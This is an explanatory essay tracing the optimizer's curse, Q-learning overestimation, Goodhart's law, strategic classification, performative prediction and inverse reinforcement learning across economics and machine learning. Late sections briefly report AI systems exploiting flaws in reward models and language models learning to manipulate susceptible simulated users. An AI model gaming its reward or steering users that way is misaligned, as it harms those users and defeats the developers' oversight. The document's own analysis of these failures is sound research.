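The name "winner's curse" comes from a 1971 article by Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield. The economist Richard Thaler explains their idea in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). When several companies estimate what the drilling rights to the same tract are worth, the one that overestimates the most tends to win the auction. Thaler counts the winner as cursed if it pays more than the tract is worth or if it makes a smaller profit than it expected.

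Capen told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, how the company encountered the problem. In the early 1960s it won nearly everything it bid on at one sale in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Before a later sale, the geologists, the geophysicists and Campbell each lowered the figures without knowing the others were doing the same, and the company bought nothing.

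In an auction, unlike in the manager's choice, all the bidders estimate the same value and each sees only their own estimate. With ten bidders and the same errors as before, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average instead of 1.09, because the estimates differ only in their errors.

Thaler also describes two precursors that are closer to the manager's case. Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 that when a firm selects a few investment projects from many, those few tend to earn less than projected. In 1984 Harrison and March called this kind of disappointment "postdecision surprise". In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews more candidates hires a better one, but is also more likely to find that the person falls short of expectations.

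James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) renamed the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed Bayesian corrections. In their opening example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. They found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. They kept this conclusion in a correction that replaced some faulty simulation results (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

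Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart. In their model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. If the goal is normally distributed too, the model is formally equivalent to the manager's problem, except that it selects everything above a cut-off instead of a single winner. They also describe three other variants. In the extremal variant, selection reaches conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, and in the adversarial variant, someone with different goals breaks it. They write that the regressional variant cannot be avoided, which is true of the gap between proxy and goal, but a manager who halves the estimates will have accurate expectations.

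### How Q-learning compounds the error

In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the system estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it moves the estimate for that action towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate among the actions available next, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The highest estimate tends to be too high, so the updated estimate does too, and it may then be the highest estimate used in another update.

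Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the overestimate. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, each update is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, where γ is the discount factor. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this is 0.067γ. Over a path to a goal, overestimates of this size can add up enough to make a step far from the goal look better than a step close to it, so they expect learning to fail if γ is above about 0.94. Their simulated robot completely failed to learn its task when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one type of network, estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

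*Double Q-learning* (Hado van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette as an example. The system could place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents per dollar on average, or stop playing and receive $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates under a common learning schedule, Q-learning's estimate for every bet was more than $22. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, an excess of $1 in every update builds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = $20.

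Estimates can be too high even when the rewards involve no luck. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, studied DQN, a system that combined Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari video games. The games were deterministic, but the network's estimates were imperfect, and some became far too high. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimation began. The harm came from some estimates being more inflated than others, because the system would still have ranked the actions correctly if all the estimates had been too high by the same amount.

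### Two quantities with the same names

*Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats "optimizer's curse" and "maximization bias" as two names for one thing, though they aren't quite the same. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, notes that researchers have defined even the winner's curse in three ways. One definition compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, and another with the true value of the best option.

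For the manager, the first gap is 2.18 − 1.09 = 1.09, and the second is 2.18 − 1.54 = 0.64. Smith and Winkler use "disappointment" for the gap to the winner's own value. Thrun and Schwartz calculated the gap to the best option's value, because Q-learning is meant to estimate that value. The two gaps are equal if all the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler's opening example and Thrun and Schwartz's formula both assume this, which may be why people miss the difference.

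### Comparing the remedies

Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate, which economists call bid shading. Atlantic Richfield bid about 30% of what it thought a tract was worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Shading should usually increase with the number of rivals, since a bidder who beats fifty rivals is more likely to have overestimated than one who beats two. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin that Thaler describes, people made money in small groups but bid more aggressively in groups of six or seven. In those larger groups they lost $0.88 per auction, when bidding according to theory would have earned them $4.68.

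A bidder who shades bids also loses sales, while a manager who halves every estimate loses nothing. Thaler suggests that these lost sales gave the engineers a reason to publish, because the whole industry would profit if everyone bid less. A research executive at the company called it "legalized collusion".

The manager's halving is a special case of Bayesian shrinkage, which uses all the data and gives the right expectation for the chosen option. But it requires a good idea of how widely the true values and the errors vary. Companies that run many similar experiments can learn this from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested at Meta that reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

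Van Hasselt's double estimator doesn't need such knowledge. It splits the data in two, chooses an option using one part and estimates that option's value using the other. Suppose each of the manager's estimates is the average of two noisier measurements. Choosing on the first measurement alone gets a project worth 0.89 on average, and the second measurement of that project also averages 0.89. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but the project is worth less than the average of 1.09 the manager would get by choosing on both measurements. Double Q-learning avoids much of this loss by using both sets of estimates to choose actions and separating them only when it updates.

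The double estimator is also biased, though. Van Hasselt proves that on average it never exceeds the best option's value and may fall short of it. In the manager's case it is too low by 0.65, about as much as the ordinary estimate is too high. Van Hasselt saw something similar in a small maze-like task, where Double Q-learning's estimates were hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, but it performed much better.

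Ensembles average the estimates of several separately trained models. If the manager averaged four estimates with independent errors, the winner would be overrated by 0.34 instead of 1.09. But if half of the error variance is common to all the models, the winner would be overrated by at least 0.63 however many models were averaged. A more cautious approach lowers an option's score when the models disagree about it, which helps if disagreement is a good guide to error.

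### Who knew of which work

Smith and Winkler cite Capen and colleagues, Brown, and Harrison and March, but nothing on reinforcement learning. Thrun and Schwartz cite no economics. Van Hasselt's 2010 paper cites Thaler, Smith and Winkler, and the oil engineers Capen and colleagues. It doesn't cite Thrun and Schwartz, who had worked on the problem in reinforcement learning, and it describes the problem with taking the maximum as something earlier work had overlooked. The 2015 paper credits Thrun and Schwartz as the first to investigate it.

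Statisticians duplicated some of the work too. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman recalls publishing a paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007 that overlapped a lot with Smith and Winkler's. Both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, but each contained a good deal that the other lacked. The two teams worked independently, although Smith and Winkler had cited a textbook that Gelman co-wrote. By Gelman's count, only three papers have cited the 2007 paper.

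Manheim and Garrabrant don't mention the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse in their text. They may well have known of both, since the Arbital page that explains the two curses together with Goodhart's law credits Garrabrant with one of its observations.

Machine learning researchers would probably not have fixed Q-learning sooner by reading the economists. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested subtracting an estimate of the excess, much as a bidder does. They also suggested training the system to predict low values where it has little data, which resembles shrinkage. Van Hasselt explains that subtraction is hard in practice because the excess depends on the number of actions and on distributions that the system doesn't know.

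The double estimator is a better candidate for a missed result. Van Hasselt knew of no earlier discussion of it, but statisticians had long chosen models on some of their data and evaluated them on the rest. Thrun and Schwartz could have applied this idea in 1993, but it isn't among their remedies. Reinforcement learning researchers were also slow to adopt the double estimator. Five years after *Double Q-learning*, the 2015 version of DQN still used the ordinary maximum. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed one term in its update rule, using a second network that DQN already had, and got much higher scores in several games.

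People who have experience with a problem may not recognise it elsewhere. Thaler reports an experiment in which construction managers, who bid for contracts as part of their job, fell for the winner's curse as often as students. The experimenters concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own business that did not carry over to an auction with the same structure.

### Selection against a learned reward model

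In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The developer makes the same kind of choice as the manager, but among answers instead of projects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton included this method in their 2023 experiments, which used the large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The large model's score roughly followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

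The simple statistical account does not predict the fall. In the table above, the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value widens, but the true value keeps rising. The account does predict slow progress. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true rewards are normally distributed, even a perfect judge choosing among N answers gains only about √(2 log N) standard deviations.

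The account works well when errors come from small samples. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test questions. They checked the results on 600 other questions. The loop's final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when it kept reusing 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. In separate runs with 16 questions, shrinking the winners' measured advantages reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to within 0.6 points of zero.

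But better estimates did not lead to better instructions. Hu and Tang tried a Bayesian acceptance rule, and also tried choosing a version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, neither method beat the simple rule of accepting every apparent improvement. One possible reason is that a version accepted by luck has an inflated score that is hard for later versions to beat, which makes the simple rule stricter than it looks.

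More test questions average out luck, but a reward model that overrates an answer will overrate it again. The distribution of errors also matters. Suppose the analyst's errors are as before, except that one estimate in a hundred contains an extra error with a standard deviation of 1,000, such as a misplaced decimal point might cause. With 10, 100 and 1,000 options, the winner's true value averages about 1.03, 1.07 and 0.02. With 1,000 options, a wildly inflated estimate nearly always wins, so the manager does little better than choosing at random. Halving the estimates doesn't help, because the same option is still highest. A manager who knew about the rare errors could reject implausibly high estimates, but would have to know roughly which values are plausible.

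Rare large errors can therefore produce a rise and a fall, but in this example they can't make the winner worse than a random choice. That happens only if high scores systematically go with low value, which can be because the proxy is missing features or because a system learns where the scoring is wrong. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, had found a flaw that worked every time, so they weren't relying on lucky errors. A second reward model trained on the same human judgements may have the same flaw, in which case a double estimator or an ensemble would confirm the inflated score.

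Arbital similarly objects that Bayesian shrinkage assumes the prior and the estimates of error are right, and that a wide enough search will find the places where they are wrong. The page adds that caution based on uncertainty may fade as a system learns. If developers define the target badly, the system may avoid harmful actions only until it works out what the definition implies. Arbital also acknowledges that nobody had yet worked out exactly when optimising a proxy goes badly wrong. It credits Garrabrant with the observation that choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy when proxy and goal are positively correlated and jointly normal.

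## Rules and predictions that people respond to

When the manager chose among the ten projects, the analyst's errors were accidental. If each project had a sponsor who knew the highest estimate would win, the sponsors would have a reason to inflate their figures. Any correction the manager based on past errors could then fail, because the sponsors would adjust to it. Economists say that a mechanism, such as an auction, a voting rule or a credit score, fails through manipulation when people's responses to it defeat its purpose.

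### Rules that make honesty pay

A rule is incentive compatible if participants do best by truthfully reporting what they privately know. An auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid is not incentive compatible, because someone who bids what the item is worth to them can't make a profit. If two bidders' valuations are independent and evenly spread between $0 and $100, each does best to bid half their valuation when the other does the same. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid their full valuation, whatever the others do.

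According to the revelation principle, any outcome that participants reach by playing a mechanism strategically can also be reached by a mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. The designer builds the strategy into the rule. In the first auction, the auctioneer could ask each person for their valuation and enter a bid of half that amount for them. No one would gain by lying, because half their valuation was already the bid they wanted to make. Economists looking for the best mechanism can therefore consider only those in which honesty is an equilibrium.

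This argument assumes that lying takes no money or effort. Manipulating a score usually takes some, such as paying for a coaching course or writing a fake review, and then the principle can fail.

### A model of a manipulated score

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on some feature, and each unit of it is worth b to the applicant. Inflating the feature by m units costs the applicant (c/2)m². The marginal benefit is b and the marginal cost is cm, so the applicant stops when the two are equal, at m = b/c, and the score rises by b × b/c = b²/c. With b = 2 and c = 4, the applicant inflates the feature by half a unit and gains 1 at a cost of 0.5.

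*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist the law is named after, applies this model to a statistician who fits a formula to honest data and then publishes it. If several features are equally costly to inflate, every score rises by the sum of the squared weights divided by c. Ridge regression, a standard machine learning method, limits the sum of squared weights to stop a formula from fitting noise in the data. Here, the limit also caps the error from manipulation.

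They call this only a rough remedy, because the statistician can remove the error completely. Everyone inflates by the same amount, so the bank can subtract 1 from every score and leave the weights alone. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate a feature, those with more of it inflate it more, and the bank has to lower the weight instead. With c = 4, a published weight of about 1.46 has the same effect as a weight of 2 on honest data. More generally, the statistician can work out how people would respond to each candidate formula, add those responses to the training data, and choose the formula that then predicts best.

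People still manipulate even though the predictions are manipulation-proof. Every applicant spends 0.5 to raise their score by 1, which the bank then subtracts. An applicant who didn't manipulate would save 0.5 but end up with a score 1 lower. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted this waste would choose a stronger ridge penalty than a statistician who cares only about accuracy.

Only a rule that ignores the feature gives nobody a reason to inflate it, because if the bank's score depended on the feature at all, a small enough inflation would gain more than it cost. The bank can learn something from the feature only because inflating it is costly.

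### Signalling and strategic classification

The bank's correction also requires everyone to have the same c. The economist Michael Spence showed in a 1973 paper on the job market that differences in cost can help. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and a unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and others 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, able workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Only able workers get the education, so employers can use it to identify them even if it teaches nothing.

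This works because cost varies with ability. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ both in the feature they would have without any incentive, which the designer wants to know, and in their ability to game it, which corresponds to 1/c. For example, a search engine can't tell whether a website ranks highly because it is relevant or because its owner is good at search engine optimisation.

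In the simplest version of the model, suppose the two traits are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the designer has already subtracted the average inflation. The average squared error is then (1 − w)² + w⁴, where w is the weight on the observed feature.

| Rule | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit to honest data | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.32 |
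| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who keeps refitting the rule moves the weight from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the designer uses the data, but it improves the data by reducing gaming. The best weight, 0.59, is hard to maintain because once people have responded to it, the new data would justify 0.74. The designer has to commit to a lower weight than the data would justify, which a bank with many competitors may be unable to do.

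Computer scientists developed a similar model independently. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that admits children according to the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, admission is worth 2 more to a family than rejection, and a book costs 0.1. Families will buy up to 19 books, because at 20 they would only break even. The school can therefore set its threshold at 120 books. Families that started with more than 100 will buy any they need to qualify, and the rest won't. As in Spence's example, the threshold selects the right families, but some of them have to pay to meet it.

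Hardt and colleagues also showed that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the cost of a change is essentially the difference between the costs of two states, as with books. For general costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their algorithm on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, with simulated gaming by the spammers. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong.

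### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

People also respond to predictions that nobody intended as rules. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately by Herbert Simon, that a published forecast can still be accurate. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but every point by which a forecast exceeds 50% makes half a percent of voters switch to the underdog. A forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% would come true. Such a forecast always exists if the result changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph of result against forecast, a continuous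 curve from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites authors who object that the continuity assumption rarely holds in social life. Suppose a city rations water whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is at least 50%. Rationing always prevents a shortage, and without it a shortage is certain. No single forecast is right, because a forecast of 50% or more prevents the shortage and a lower one guarantees it.

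The same work describes John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations as built on the 1954 proofs. In a rational-expectations equilibrium, people make the best possible use of the available information, and when they act on their expectations, the economy turns out as they expected, apart from chance. Morgenstern had objected to an earlier version of this idea, perfect foresight, in a 1935 article translated in part in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025). A person with perfect foresight would need to know how their own actions and everyone else's affect prices.

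Robert Lucas applied this reasoning to policy in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that governments could lower unemployment by raising inflation. But if employers hire more only when inflation surprises them, they will soon come to expect inflation that a government raises deliberately. The Lucas critique is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, so a model has to explain behaviour through things that the policy leaves unchanged, such as preferences and technology. The critique gives a reason for the collapse that Goodhart observed. Hennessy and Goodhart apply Lucas's remedy by adding people's responses to the training data.

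### Performative stability and optimality

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption and let the population depend on the deployed model. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from its deployment, no other model would have lower error. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that would result from its own deployment.

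They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same example works with loans. Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would default if predictions had no effect. The bank charges people more if it considers them risky, which makes them more likely to default, and less if it considers them safe, which makes them less likely to default. For each percentage point that the predicted default rate is above or below 50%, the actual rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point.

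| Model | Predicted default rate, riskier group | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates differences in risk, which pushes riskier borrowers towards default and safer ones away from it, making both groups easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A bank that cared about its borrowers or its profits might not want this model, because it is optimal only in minimizing prediction error.

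In Frankel and Kartik's problem, the fixed point is performatively stable and the best rule is performatively optimal. The optimum is less extreme than the stable rule because relying more on the data makes people harder to predict. In the bank's loan example, relying more on the data makes people easier to predict, so the optimum is more extreme than the stable rule. The loan example supports the claim in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the subject is more than a repackaging of Goodhart's law, since acting on the predictions strengthens the statistical regularity.

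Retraining leads to the stable model here. The bank predicts 70%, sees 74%, predicts 74%, sees 74.8%, and approaches 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this works in general if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curve bends, and β measures how sensitive the curve's slope is to changes in the model or the data. For the election forecast, this means a one-point change in the forecast must move the result by less than a point. If it moved the result by a point and a half, a forecast of 54% would still come true, but a forecaster who started at 60% and kept updating would see results of 45%, then 67.5%, then about 34%.

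Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case with stronger responses in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error.

For a single public forecast of a single number, a stable forecast is the same as the 1954 economists' correct forecast. It is also the rational-expectations forecast if people adopt it as their own expectation. In general, the concepts differ. The 1954 argument assumes that a forecaster could predict perfectly in private, so a correct public forecast has no error left to reduce and is optimal as well as stable. Performative prediction allows for chance, imperfect models, and separate predictions for each person that change their features as well as the outcome. It requires only the institution's predictions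 to fit the data, not people's beliefs, so Morgenstern's objection to perfect foresight doesn't apply.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returned to the 1954 question and proved that an institution can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, meaning predictions that match outcomes on average, even if people respond abruptly. The method relies on randomness. In the water example, the city could announce just under 50% half the time and just over 50% otherwise, and a shortage would occur half the time.

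Perdomo also proved that calibrated predictions can be useless. Suppose forecasts of an event are completely self-fulfilling, so that the event's probability becomes whatever is forecast. Forecasts of 50% and 100% are then both perfectly calibrated, but the first predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss, while the second is never wrong.

### Performativity and looping effects

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something, such as make a promise. Sociologists extended it to economics. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises Donald MacKenzie's three grades of performativity. In the first, people use a model; in the second, using it changes their behaviour; and in the third, which MacKenzie named Barnesian, the change makes the world more like the model. The standard example is a formula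 for pricing options, whose predictions became more accurate as traders adopted it. Prices moved towards the formula while the formula stayed the same, whereas in the loan example the bank's model also changes.

In what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping effects, the category also changes in response to the people it describes. When psychiatrists described multiple personality, some patients learned the description and came to fit it, and the psychiatrists then revised the description to suit the patients. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework doesn't adequately capture this. One reason is that it assumes deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whereas a diagnosis may affect people differently once they have lived with it for a decade. It also treats the outcome as a fixed category, which works reasonably well for loan defaults but not for diagnoses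 whose meaning changes.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects that the computer scientists treat performativity as a technical problem and look for an equilibrium, when institutions should keep engaging with the people affected. The mathematical results partly support this objection, since a stable model can be the worst one available. But the results are also useful to institutions that do this, because they show that a good fit to current data is no evidence that a model is harmless.

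### Which results were new

Several ideas in *Performative Prediction* restated earlier work. The 1954 papers had already proved that self-consistent predictions exist. The newer paper's distinction between stability and optimality is an instance of a much older one in game theory, between a Nash equilibrium, in which players respond to each other, and a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first. Frankel and Kartik had posted their version of this distinction about six months before *Performative Prediction* appeared.

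Retraining also had precedents. Since the 1930s economists had used the cobweb model, in which farmers plant according to last year's price, to study when repeated adjustments of this kind settle down. In 1989 Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent analysed when people who keep refitting a statistical model arrive at rational expectations. Perdomo and colleagues added a general condition under which retraining settles down for models with many parameters. They also proved that retraining can fail if any of the condition's assumptions is dropped, and estimated how much data each round needs.

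The economics described here has weaker precedents for the learning guarantees and the hardness results. Spence assumes that the designer knows how people respond, as do Frankel and Kartik. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) instead has the designer learn by publishing one classifier after another. It measures success by Stackelberg regret, which compares the designer's losses with those the best fixed classifier would have produced, given how people would have responded to it.

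The machine learning authors differed in how much they credited economists. Hardt and colleagues named Goodhart's law and used Stackelberg's model, but cited no economics papers. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) discussed both Spence and earlier work by Frankel and Kartik. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) cited Spence, as well as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask paper. Perdomo and colleagues said performativity was well studied in policy-making and cited MacKenzie, but not Lucas, Spence, Simon, or Grunberg and Modigliani. Three of the four researchers later credited economists more fully. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey opens with Morgenstern and presents the retraining theorem as an analogue of the 1954 result, and Perdomo's 2025 paper describes the problem as central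 to the Lucas critique.

Credit also went the other way. Frankel and Kartik, and Hennessy and Goodhart, cite *Strategic Classification*.

### When the responder is an AI system or its users

Training a language model with a penalty on drift involves the same trade-off that the applicant faces. If padding an answer by m earns an extra reward of bm and a penalty of (c/2)m², training that finds the maximum will settle on m = b/c. The bank's best remedy doesn't work here, because subtracting b²/c from the reward for every answer doesn't change which answers score higher. The reward would then accurately estimate the quality of the final answers, but they would still be padded. That correction suits the bank because it wants to learn about people who already exist, whereas the developer uses the score to shape behaviour. Lowering b does reduce padding, so the ridge penalty and Frankel and Kartik's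 advice to underuse the data are more relevant to training than the exact correction.

Developers can also collect new human judgements of the system's latest answers and refit the reward model. This resembles retraining, and Frankel and Kartik's result suggests that it may settle on a worse reward than one the developer could have committed to. It may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction, because a system's behaviour determines what data it sees. But their theorem that retraining settles requires an error curve with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack. It also requires a weak response, whereas developers use reinforcement learning to change behaviour a lot.

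The economic models also assume that people respond to the rule as soon as they know it. A system in training responds only to rewards for behaviour it has tried, so a flaw in the reward can have no effect for a long time and then have a large one. A reward may seem manipulation-proof only because the system has not yet tried the behaviour that would exploit it.

The theory applies more directly to an AI system's users, who respond to its predictions and recommendations. It also covers training models on text that earlier models generated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining converges if such text makes up a small enough share of the training data.

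When the people responding are a system's users, the main concern is that the system will steer them. A recommendation system refitted to past clicks may change people's tastes, but the fitting procedure doesn't search for changes that would make its predictions more accurate. Training a system on what users do after it acts can reward such changes. For example, the language models that learned to manipulate susceptible simulated users had been trained on those users' feedback. In that setting, moving from a stable model towards an optimal one could harm users even as it makes the system more accurate.

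## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Lucas advised economists to build their models on things that policy changes don't affect, such as preferences. Economists can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices, an approach they call revealed preference. Machine learning researchers do something similar when nobody can write down a reward function for a task, and infer one from demonstrations. Each field derived a model of repeated choices with lasting consequences in a different way, and the two models have been proved equivalent.

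Economists infer preferences from behaviour using dynamic discrete choice models, in which people choose among a limited number of options and today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. In a well-known 1987 study, John Rust looked at when the maintenance manager of a Wisconsin bus company replaced engines, and worked out what costs would explain those decisions. In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It finds a reward function that explains behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. In 2008 and 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed the version that matches the economists' model. Control engineers had asked a similar question much earlier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman in 1964.

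### Two derivations of one formula

Suppose someone looks after a bus and decides each month whether to service it. The bus is in good condition the month after a service and worn otherwise. An observer who knows this sees them service the bus 69% of the time, whether it is in good condition or worn.

Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let β be the discount factor, which is 0.9 here. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the next state. Someone who always took the action with the highest Q would do the same thing every time the bus was in the same condition. This person's choices vary, so the model must include something to explain the variation.

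Economists assume that the person has reasons the observer can't see. They model these reasons as a private shock to each action each month, such as a mechanic being ill, and assume the person picks the action with the highest sum of Q and shock. The shocks follow an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution. The probability that a shock is at most x is exp(−e⁻ˣ), before the distribution is shifted to have mean zero. The derivation then takes three steps.

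1. For one action, the probability that Q plus shock is at most x is exp(−e^Q × e⁻ˣ).
2. The shocks are independent, so the probability that every action's total is at most x is the product of these terms, exp(−S × e⁻ˣ), where S is the sum of e^Q over the actions. This is the original distribution moved up by log S. The highest total therefore averages log S once the shocks average zero.
3. The same mathematics describes a race between alarms, each ringing at random at a rate of e^Q, where the first to ring is the chosen action. An alarm's chance of ringing first is its share of the total rate, so the person chooses action a with probability e^Q(s, a) / S.

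In the machine learning version there are no shocks, and the person chooses the probabilities π(a) directly. They maximise the average Q plus the entropy of π, which is −Σ π(a) log π(a) and is largest when every action is equally likely. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so Q(s, a) − log π(a) must be the same for every action. The probabilities are therefore proportional to e^Q, which again gives π(a) = e^Q(s, a) / S. The maximum value is the average of Q − log π, which is log S.

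The choice rule and the value of a state are therefore the same in both versions. Putting log S in place of the value of the next state gives the same Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the values of later ones:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[log Σ e^Q(s′, a′)]

E is the average over possible next states s′, and the sum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The equation has exactly one solution when β is below 1. Economists call the choice rule multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it softmax. Developers also use it to fit reward models to comparisons made by many people.

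For the bus, a servicing rate of 69% means that servicing has a Q 0.8 higher than skipping, since e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + 1) = 0.69. If skipping has a Q of zero, the value of having the choice is log(e^0.8 + 1) = 1.17. The average Q of the chosen action accounts for 0.55 of this. In the machine learning version, the other 0.62 is the entropy bonus. In the economists' version, it is the average shock of the chosen action, which is positive because an action is more likely to be chosen when its shock is high. The winning project's error was favourable for the same reason when the manager chose among ten, but that was an error in the manager's estimate, whereas the shock is a real benefit.

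*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, shocks that are independent across actions and dates, and an entropy bonus whose weight equals the scale of the shocks. Under these assumptions, the two models give the same probability to every sequence of states and actions, so no amount of behavioural data could distinguish them. The softmax formula and the equivalence both fail if the shocks are normally distributed or persist from month to month.

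In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how the fields estimate a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as a route's length and travel time. In machine learning, Ziebart and colleagues looked for the most random behaviour whose average features equal those in the data. Economists look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Both methods give the same answer, because the probability of the data is highest exactly when the model's average features match the observed ones.

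The proof does not cover every inverse reinforcement learning method. Ng and Russell's original method assumed that people always take the best action, and picked a reward under which the observed behaviour scored far higher than the alternatives. Ziebart's 2008 version measured the entropy of whole sequences of events, including randomness in the environment, which makes the modelled person seek risk. The 2010 version fixed this by counting only the randomness in the person's choices.

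Cao and colleagues say the earlier formula implicitly assumes that people are short-sighted, and *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar criticism. This is fair when outcomes are uncertain but too harsh for a road network, where a driver's turn determines where they go next. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) proves that fully forward-looking drivers who don't discount the future produce exactly the 2008 formula, because the values of the places along the way cancel out.

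### What still differs

The two fields disagree about where randomness comes from. Economists treat people as always choosing what is best for them at the time, and as looking random only to someone who can't see the shocks that affect their choices. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention a possible justification for using entropy by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which it measures the effort of finding out about the options, but this covers only one-off choices.

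Other researchers treat the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust put Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, in this group. The distinction matters when acting on the inferred preferences. Suppose that servicing is worth 0.8 more than skipping in a single choice, and a well-meaning authority makes it compulsory. Both interpretations fit the observed 69% rate of servicing, but the person's average payoff falls from 1.17 to 0.8 if they skip for real but unseen reasons, and rises from 0.55 to 0.8 if they skip by mistake.

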